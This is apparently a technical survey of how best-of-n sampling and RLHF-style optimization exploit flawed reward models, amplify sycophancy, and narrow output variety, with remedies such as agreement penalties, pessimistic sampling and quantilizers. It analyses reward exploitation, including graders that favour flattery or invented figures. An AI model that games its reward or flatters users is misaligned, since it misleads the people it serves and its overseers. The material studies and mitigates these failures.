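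The match improves for long responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two distributions converge, measured per token, when the tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. But n must grow exponentially with length. At a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, a response of 200 tokens would need e²⁰ samples, or about 485 million. The match can also be close with far fewer samples. In a simulation in the 2024 paper, with random probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence between the two distributions stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

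Random rewards are a mild test because a real grader's errors may not look random. In the four-response example, where one response has an extreme score, the methods favor different bad responses. The tilt mostly shifts probability to D because D's reward is so large, while best-of-4 returns flattery more than twice as often as D.

Other samplers connect the two methods. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It becomes best-of-n as β goes to 0 and the tilt as n grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this sampler and bounds its loss of true reward. Khalaf and colleagues draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilt's for the same average reward.

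### Which behaviors become more common

Since both methods reweight the reference policy, one line of algebra covers them. Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows some behavior, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. Let w(y) be the weight, scaled so that its average under the reference policy is 1. The frequency of the behavior after optimization is the reference policy's average of g × w, and before optimization it was the average of g. The difference is the covariance of g and w:

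change in frequency = Cov_ref(g, w)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for the tilt, where w = exp(r/β)/Z, and for best-of-n without ties, where w = n F^(n−1). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a reward model.) A behavior therefore becomes more likely exactly when it correlates positively with the weight under the reference policy. In the example with β = 1, flattery has a weight of 1.23, so its probability rises from 0.15 to 0.184. D has a weight of 9.1, and each good response has a weight of 0.45.

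This result has no entropy term, so two reference policies with very different entropies will change by the same amount if the covariance is the same.

Suppose a behavior is either present or absent in a response, and let p be its frequency under the reference policy. The covariance, and therefore the change in frequency, equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average weight of responses with the behavior and the average weight of those without it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and zero when the model always or never shows the behavior. In those last two cases the frequency can't change, because reweighting only moves probability between responses the model already gives.

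Equivalently, optimization multiplies the odds of the behavior by the ratio of the two average weights. If this ratio is 20, a model that agrees with a user's mistake half the time will agree 95% of the time after optimization, while one that agrees once in a thousand times will do so only 2% of the time. A model that is certain of a fact is therefore largely protected from a biased reward, even if it can state that fact in thousands of ways. A larger reward gap or a smaller β weakens this protection by raising the ratio. For example, D began at 5%, but with β = 0.5 the tilted model would return it 91% of the time. Certainty also protects bad behavior, so a reward that favors honesty can do little to change a model that almost always flatters.

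### Why the direction can reverse

Stronger optimization can reverse a change that mild optimization produces. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and only average rewards matter. Flattery has a proxy reward of 2, and the other three responses average 1.18, so mild optimization makes flattery more common. When β is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the response with the highest reward, which is D, a report with made-up figures. The tilt returns flattery 19% of the time at β = 2, 18% at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.5. Flattery becomes rarer than under the reference policy once β drops below about 0.79. Best-of-n has the same reversal, returning flattery 50% of the time at n = 8 and 4% at n = 64.

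Shapira and colleagues construct a more hopeful case. All responses that agree with the user's mistake have a reward of 1, most corrections have a reward of 0, and a few excellent corrections have a very high reward. If the excellent corrections are rare enough, corrections have a lower average reward than agreement, so weak optimization increases agreement. Strong optimization reduces agreement because it favors the excellent corrections. If a few agreeable responses have extremely high rewards instead, weak optimization can reduce agreement and strong optimization can increase it. So a developer who measures sycophancy after light training can't safely extrapolate to heavier training, even with the same reward.

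### Sycophancy and the preference data behind it

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The covariance result explains how optimization amplifies sycophancy but not why agreement would earn a higher reward. Shapira and colleagues trace the higher reward to the raters who compare responses. To measure the raters' preference, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing response to a correcting one. If the reward model's assumptions about preferences hold and it has unlimited data, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

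Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favors correction. Suppose they choose four-fifths of the agreeing responses 70% of the time, but the remaining fifth only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative because the losses in that last fifth are so lopsided. Real preferences may also violate the model's assumptions, and Shapira and colleagues give an example in which the log-odds are positive but the learned reward favors correction.

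They suspect the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake, but they didn't test this.

The experiments measured how often existing reward models favor agreement with the user. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, which adds a user's opinion to questions from standard tests such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Some prompts suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the responses: a DeBERTa-v3 model with about 0.4 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and Beaver-7B.

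Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward favored correction on most of them. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. However, the two sets of instructions may also have produced different tones, and a reward model could be responding to an encouraging style. One of the prompts also asks for the model's favorite color, where there is no mistake to correct.

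Shapira and colleagues then used the sign of the reward gap to predict what best-of-n would do to a different model, a supervised fine-tune of Llama 3 8B. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. The theorem made some such relationship inevitable, since the same reward model scored and selected the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that another model had been instructed to write, and the result shows that its sign carried over to responses written without such instructions. The experiment tests the direction of the drift and doesn't establish how large it would be elsewhere.

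The evidence on training is more limited. The same Llama model was more sycophantic after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, than before. This fits the theory, but we can't separate the effect of the reward from everything else that changed by comparing one pair of models.

The theory also does not imply that chatbots will grow steadily more sycophantic, since developers can change the reward. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) found that leading models are measurably sycophantic but not becoming more so. The participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, which is some reason to doubt that raters' preference for agreement is universal.

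### A penalty for agreement

If the problem is a reward gap, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference policy:

λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over the other responses. Among all policies that meet the condition, the penalized policy has the smallest KL divergence from the tilted policy the developer would have used without the penalty. When the reward already favors correction, the penalty is zero.

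In the four-response example with β = 1, a penalty of 0.25 on flattery lowers its probability from 0.184 back to 0.15. The freed probability goes to the other responses in proportion to what they already had. More than half goes to D, which rises from 0.454 to 0.473. The penalty reduces flattery as intended, but it leaves the grader's other errors in place or slightly increases their effect.

A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds sycophancy constant on average. They didn't test either version. They point instead to earlier work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). In that work, subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The measure can come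 from a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations. Any such detector makes mistakes, and optimization can exploit them just as it exploits flaws in the original reward.

### What the theorems assume

The result for the tilt assumes an ideal optimizer that can set the distribution for each prompt independently. Real training usually stops before the optimum, and it adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts, so a change on one prompt can affect others. The best-of-n result doesn't need this assumption because its formula describes the sampling procedure itself. It requires only that ties don't occur or that the weight is corrected for them.

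Both results also assume a fixed reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the 2023 paper introduced, has no separate reward model to inspect beforehand. It trains the policy on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a more sycophantic model to write all the chosen responses and a less sycophantic one to write the rejected ones. The responses looked similar and innocuous, yet the trained model could become substantially more sycophantic. Training on the chosen responses alone had a much weaker effect. A developer who searched those pairs for flattery, or for a reward gap between agreement and correction, might therefore have missed the problem.

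## How far best-of-n can go before it exploits the reward model

Each extra draw gives best-of-n another chance to find a good response or one that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how these two effects trade off as n grows.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive for the number of responses involved. They treated its scores as the true reward. They also had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used most of those pairs to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The responses came from versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

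As n grew, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell, even though the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy, the results fit the formula

gain in true reward = d(a − bd)

The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times as large. The decline is slow because the divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. For example, if the peak came at 33 samples, the gain would not disappear until about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the later results for up to 60,000.

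Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher true rewards and less exploitation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence when the policy was larger. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in true reward but at much larger KL divergences, so the same divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

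Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to unusual responses, where the proxy makes a different kind of error. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy can learn to reward length and go on rewarding it in answers that are far too long. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy reward then partly selects for high errors, but on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, so the true reward keeps rising.

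The experiment leaves out errors caused by people preferring the wrong response. It treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so it could not detect exploitation of human raters.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with divergence K, using M comparisons, can then gain at most

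σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Divergence beyond roughly log M therefore buys nothing. For best-of-n, whose divergence is about log n − 1, the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The experiment treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results are better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula.

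Besides rising and then falling, the true reward can follow three other paths as n grows, according to Khalaf and colleagues: it can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the four-response example, it falls from the start because the flawed grader ranks both good responses last, so the probability of a good response under best-of-n is 0.8ⁿ.

The best-of-n curve changes direction at most once if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. Khalaf and colleagues also state that this holds whatever the true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.09 with one draw, 0.73 with 25, 0.31 with 300 and 0.99 with 5,000. Unless the true reward is known to meet the condition, a developer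 who sees the average start to fall can't be sure that the best n has passed.

### Coverage and reward-model error

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues study how much true reward any selection method must lose because of errors in the reward model. They measure this loss, called regret, against a comparison policy π* that gives good responses. The minimum regret depends on two quantities.

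One is the coverage coefficient C, the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π*. A large C means poor coverage. If π* keeps only the good responses, in their original proportions, C is one divided by their total probability under π_ref. That is 1/0.80, or 1.25, in the four-response example, and 100 if only one response in a hundred is good.

The other is the reward model's error ε. Its square is the average squared difference between the proxy reward and the true reward, taken over ordinary draws from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and n large enough to make a good draw likely, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

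C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The left-hand term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The term ε√n grows because best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, as described in the previous section. The average squared error over the responses it returns is therefore at most nε², so the average error is at most ε√n.

Errors can grow this fast. Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one worthless response, which has probability 0.001 and gets the highest score. The average squared error is 0.001, and a single random draw almost never returns that response, but best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n above a small constant, there are problems on which the regret of best-of-n is about ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. This is a worst case, and extra draws do no harm if the highest-scoring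 responses are good.

Even with the best n, the regret guarantee for best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems best-of-n can do no better. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times ε. Best-of-n has this limit because raising n widens the search but also increases the risk of selecting a response that benefits from the reward model's mistakes.

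No method can avoid the loss entirely. For any way of selecting responses, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

¼ √C × ε

Suppose good responses make up 1% of draws. The reward model could be wrong by 10ε on every one of them and still have an average squared error of only ε², if it is exact on the other 99%. Drawing more samples can't show whether those good responses are better or worse than their scores, because best-of-n has no access to the true reward. Lowering this floor requires a better reward model or a reference policy that gives good responses more often.

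### Pessimistic rejection sampling

An earlier remedy for exploitation, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies, is to combine several reward models. Huang and colleagues keep the single reward model and change how the program selects a response. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

½ Σ π_ref(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]²

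The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare responses more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the four-response example, always giving D, the invented report, has 4.3 times the KL divergence of always giving A, but 19 times the chi-squared divergence.

With a coefficient β on this penalty, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max{0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β}

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight of a response grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With β = 1 in the example, λ is 0.30 and D gets a probability of 0.185. If the grader raised D's score from 4 to 10, D would get 0.47, compared with more than 0.99 under the KL penalty with β = 1.

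To sample from this distribution, the program:

1. draws n responses and scores them;
2. sets λ so that the average weight of those responses is one;
3. goes through the responses in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight;
4. returns the first response it accepts, or one extra draw if it accepts none.

In the example, if 4 is the highest reward the grader can give, the program accepts D every time it comes up, C 46% of the time, and A or B 19% of the time. It needs about 3.7 draws on average.

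Here n only sets the amount of computation, while β controls caution. A response's weight can't exceed roughly the maximum reward divided by β, however many samples the program draws. Setting β to ε/√C guarantees regret of at most a constant times √C × ε, which matches the lower bound for all methods. Developers rarely know C or ε, so in practice they have to tune β.

Huang and colleagues used four small open models to compare the method with best-of-n at n = 8,192 on GSM8K, a grade-school math test. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sampled answer, for the weakest reward model (OASST, 1.4 billion parameters) and the largest (ARMO-RM).

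| Model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-n | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, 8,192 draws made every model less accurate than a single draw, and pessimism removed the loss. With ARMO-RM, best-of-n scored higher than pessimism on all four models, though only the gap for Mistral-7B is clearly larger than the margin of error. The experimental setup favors pessimism, because the researchers tuned its β but left n fixed. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally.

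That tie may have occurred because GSM8K answers are simply right or wrong, and in theory best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal for such tasks. Pessimism should help more with finer distinctions, such as whether every step of a proof is correct, but the experiments didn't cover those. On GSM8K, pessimism did protect against drawing too many samples, which is valuable when nobody knows the right n.

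### Choosing where to stop

Khalaf and colleagues look directly for the right amount of optimization in three methods: best-of-n, soft best-of-n (where β sets how strongly the choice favors high rewards), and their own variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of additional samples with mean μ.

Their program, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles, estimates how the average true reward depends on n, μ or β, and solves for the setting at which that average stops changing. For soft best-of-n, this happens when the true reward and the proxy quantile have zero covariance among the responses returned at that setting. Favoring high proxy scores more strongly than this lowers the average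 true reward.

In a controlled test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to one prompt from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When the two differed on only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at around 50 samples or more.

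They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model supplied the true reward. Where exploitation occurred, all three methods avoided the decline when stopped at the right point. For some proxies, the true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to optimize at all.

HedgeTune depends on the accuracy of its true scores. If they come from another reward model that, like the proxy, rewards flattery, the program will find the peak of the wrong curve. It also depends on the curve having a single peak, which is not guaranteed.

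### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the chi-squared method, which Block also worked on, is too conservative in practice because it restrains all unusual responses alike, including better ones. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each response's reward.

The penalty comes from a small network trained on the language model's ordinary responses to predict the activations in one layer of the reward model. Its prediction error is low on familiar kinds of text and higher on unfamiliar ones. To choose a response, the program multiplies this error by a constant, subtracts the result from the reward, and returns the response with the highest remaining score. The penalty adds about as much computation as scoring the responses with the reward model.

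Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

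On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar-looking response without using the reward model worked best. The reward model was so unreliable on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, that only 1.7% of the answers chosen by its scores alone were correct.

Two of the researchers' examples suggest how the penalty works. For one question, the reward model gave first place among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong one that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting answers in the wrong format, since format matters a lot on tests graded by a program.

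Familiarity is also a poor guide when a model's usual behavior is the problem. If flattery is common in the responses used to train the predictor, flattering answers will look familiar and get a small penalty, and unusually frank ones may get a large one. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks but tested them only on reasoning tasks.

### Quantilizers and the factor-n bound

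All these remedies rely on estimating where the reward model is wrong, or how far to trust it. While working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which limits the damage without any information about the errors. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution could, for instance, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

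MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to cure cancer. If people would almost never try to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease, a quantilizer probably won't either, even if that plan scores highest under its flawed goal.

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. The top fraction has total probability q, so choosing within it means dividing the probabilities there by q and setting all others to zero. Hence no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

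Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. The designer doesn't have to specify the harm for this limit to hold. Quantilizers also get the most expected usefulness of any strategy with the same limit, since they put as much probability as the limit allows on the highest-ranked actions.

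Best-of-n obeys a matching bound with n in place of 1/q. The cost of the returned response can't exceed the combined cost of all n draws, and the combined cost averages n times the cost of one draw. So

E_best-of-n[c] ≤ n E_ref[c]

If c is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest, the bound shows that best-of-n makes no kind of harm more than n times as likely. The proof doesn't depend on the reward, so the bound holds even if the reward model always gives the highest score to the worst response. The bound also applies to soft best-of-n and the familiarity penalty, since both choose from n draws. For Best-of-Poisson, the factor is the average number of draws, μ + 1.

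In the four-response example, D has a reference probability of 5%, so best-of-4 can return it at most 20% of the time, and actually returns it 18.5% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 has the same limit and reaches it, returning D 20% of the time, C 60% and a good response 20%. The quantilizer's average proxy reward is 2.20, compared with 1.96 for best-of-4. Reaching the limit is an advantage only if the grader tracks true reward well enough, and here the grader is so poor that the quantilizer's average true reward is only 0.20, compared with 0.41 for best-of-4.

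### Whether the bound is useful

The factor-n bound gives no information once n times the base rate reaches one. This happens at 20 samples for a harm that occurs in 5% of ordinary responses, and at 7 samples for flattery that occurs in 15%. At the 8,192 samples used in the GSM8K experiment, the bound limits only harms that occur in fewer than one in 8,192 ordinary responses.

Best-of-n returns a harmful response at most n times as often as a single sample does, and this limit is more useful for rare and serious harms. If one response in a million contains dangerous instructions, best-of-16 returns such a response at most 16 times in a million. Developers can also estimate the base rate before they choose n. If they check 3,000 independent responses and find no harmful ones, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, which limits the rate for best-of-16 to 1.6%. This estimate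 is only reliable if the test prompts resemble the ones users will send.

The guarantee also depends on the reference policy being fairly safe to begin with. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* justifies the approach by assuming that people may leave some failures out of the reward but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. Sycophancy may not fit this assumption, because it can be common in the model's ordinary responses and the people who compare responses may reward it without noticing.

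Repeated choices weaken the bound further. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent uses best-of-4 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Drawing four complete sequences and choosing one keeps the factor at four, but this may be impractical when actions have real effects the agent can't undo.

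A broader objection, which Google DeepMind raised in 2025, is that limiting optimization in general would probably give up too much performance. This could be true because the bound applies to good responses as well as bad ones. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct proof, best-of-16 will find it at most 16 times in a million. A developer who wants that proof needs far more samples, or training that changes the model.

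For more ordinary tasks, keeping n small may sacrifice only a modest amount of reward. If true rewards follow a normal distribution and the grader is perfect, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. Going from 16 to 1,000 samples therefore less than doubles the gain, while the factor in the harm bound grows more than sixtyfold. With an imperfect grader, the extra gain is usually smaller and can be negative.

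Developers can also set different limits for different tasks. MIRI describes a variant of Taylor's proposal that restricts a system's impact only in a chosen domain. The regret bound for best-of-n similarly supports basing the limit on the grader's accuracy, since the term that grows with n is proportional to the reward model's error. A program that checks formal proofs makes almost no errors, so a developer can safely sample thousands of proofs and keep one that passes. It is safer to draw only a few samples for advice on a business plan, where the grader may score flattery too highly.

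## Why preference training and reinforcement learning narrow a model

Unlike best-of-n, training changes the model itself, and trained chatbots usually give much less varied responses than the models they started from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of cases. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 about half the time. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for when a model loses most of the variety in its acceptable responses.

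Narrowing has four main explanations. A narrow policy may be optimal for the training objective, training may reinforce whichever responses succeed early, raters may prefer typical text, and the KL penalty may let majority preferences crowd out minority ones. All four could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions and suggest different remedies.

### An objective with a narrow optimum

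GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask how varied a policy would be if training worked perfectly. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy is the exponential tilt, and the odds between any two responses are

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose the reference policy answers a math problem with a familiar solution 9% of the time, an equally valid but unusual solution 1% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 90%. A grader gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to wrong ones. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy almost never gives a wrong answer. It gives the familiar solution about 90% of the time and the unusual one about 10%. The odds between the two solutions are still nine to one, and no choice of β changes that. If the odds had started at a thousand to one, the ideal policy would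 almost always give the familiar solution.

Unequal rewards can produce a much narrower policy. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and a reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 0.1, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second. With β = 0.01, it becomes 22,000 times as likely, and with β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, about 10⁴³ times. A KL penalty can therefore allow collapse in practice, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it prevents collapse because every response keeps a nonzero probability. With β = 0.001, the second response's probability is nonzero but too small for any user ever to see that response.

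Some researchers have hoped to preserve variety by reversing the direction of the penalty, from KL(π ‖ π_ref) to KL(π_ref ‖ π). The best policy is then

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again leave the odds unchanged. If the responses scored 0.8 and 0.7 are the only two possible, β = 0.001 now makes the first about 200 times as likely as the second. That is far less extreme than 10⁴³, but it still leaves the second response with only 0.5% of the probability.

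In the equal-reward case, the ideal policy is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed, so "collapse" is a strong word for it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this ideal the filtered model. A real network can usually only approximate it. In one of Dymetman's toy examples, one policy is right 93% of the time and has nearly the ideal mix of answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because its small gain in accuracy outweighs its large loss of variety.

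### Early success reinforces itself

The path that training takes can also narrow a model, even when the rewards are equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze training that simply raises the average reward, with no KL penalty. If every outcome has its own logit, and training adjusts the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, then

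d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. In the math example the average reward starts at 0.10, so both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.90. But the familiar one comes up nine times as often, so its logit rises at a rate of 0.081 while the other's rises at 0.009. This widens the gap between them and makes the next update more lopsided.

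Solving these equations for the example, with all the wrong answers treated as one response, gives the following odds.

| Correct responses | Odds of familiar to unusual | Probability of the unusual solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9 to 1 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 25 to 1 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 73 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 240 to 1 | 0.4% |

The unusual solution ends up rarer than it was before training, although it earned full reward every time.

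Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable overstates what the theorem shows about models trained with a KL penalty. In the same idealized setting, the penalty would eventually bring the odds back to nine to one. The feedback loop should therefore matter most when the penalty is weak or absent, or when training stops early.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across many values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The ideal policy would have kept the base model's odds, so the objective alone does not explain the result unless those odds were already extreme.

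Both groups propose changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the math example with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.22 for the unusual solution would make the two solutions equally likely. With the bonus, many runs learned to output 1 and 2 about equally often. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which removes the advantage of common outcomes. On a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm settled mostly on one region, while the corrected version covered all four.

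Neither remedy makes the reward more accurate. Dividing by frequency leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the four-response example, the flawed grader's scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4 would give D, the report with invented figures, a probability of 50%, compared with 45% under the tilt at β = 1.

### Raters prefer typical text

Preference data can narrow a model even if the optimizer is perfect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically favor familiar text, as findings in cognitive psychology would predict. They also report that preference datasets show this typicality bias.

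The tilt shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality r plus a bonus of c log π_ref(y|x) for typical text. Then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Training on these preferences therefore partly sharpens the model toward responses that were already likely, as the power distribution does. If c and β are both 0.05, the power is 2, and nine-to-one odds between equally good responses become 81 to one. If β falls to 0.01, the power is 6 and the odds exceed 500,000 to one. More preference data would not prevent this, because a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would also learn their bias.

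Example responses used in training can also narrow a model, even without raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a story cliché involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data.

### Majorities crowd out minorities

Raters can also disagree. If 80% prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, a standard reward model scores the two answers log 4, or 1.39, apart. With β = 0.1, the tilt raises the 4:1 preference ratio to the tenth power, so the policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, assuming the reference policy favors neither. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that both RLHF and DPO amplify majority preferences this way and attribute the effect to the KL penalty.

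That attribution needs some care, because without a penalty the ideal policy would give only the majority's answer. The difficulty is that the penalty does two jobs with one coefficient, as rewriting it shows:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

The entropy H(π) favors variety. The sum, which is the negative of the cross-entropy, favors responses that the reference policy finds likely. A developer who raises β to get more variety also ties the model more closely to the reference policy. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy its own coefficient η and leaves β on the other term. The best policy becomes

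π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/η) exp(r(x,y)/η)

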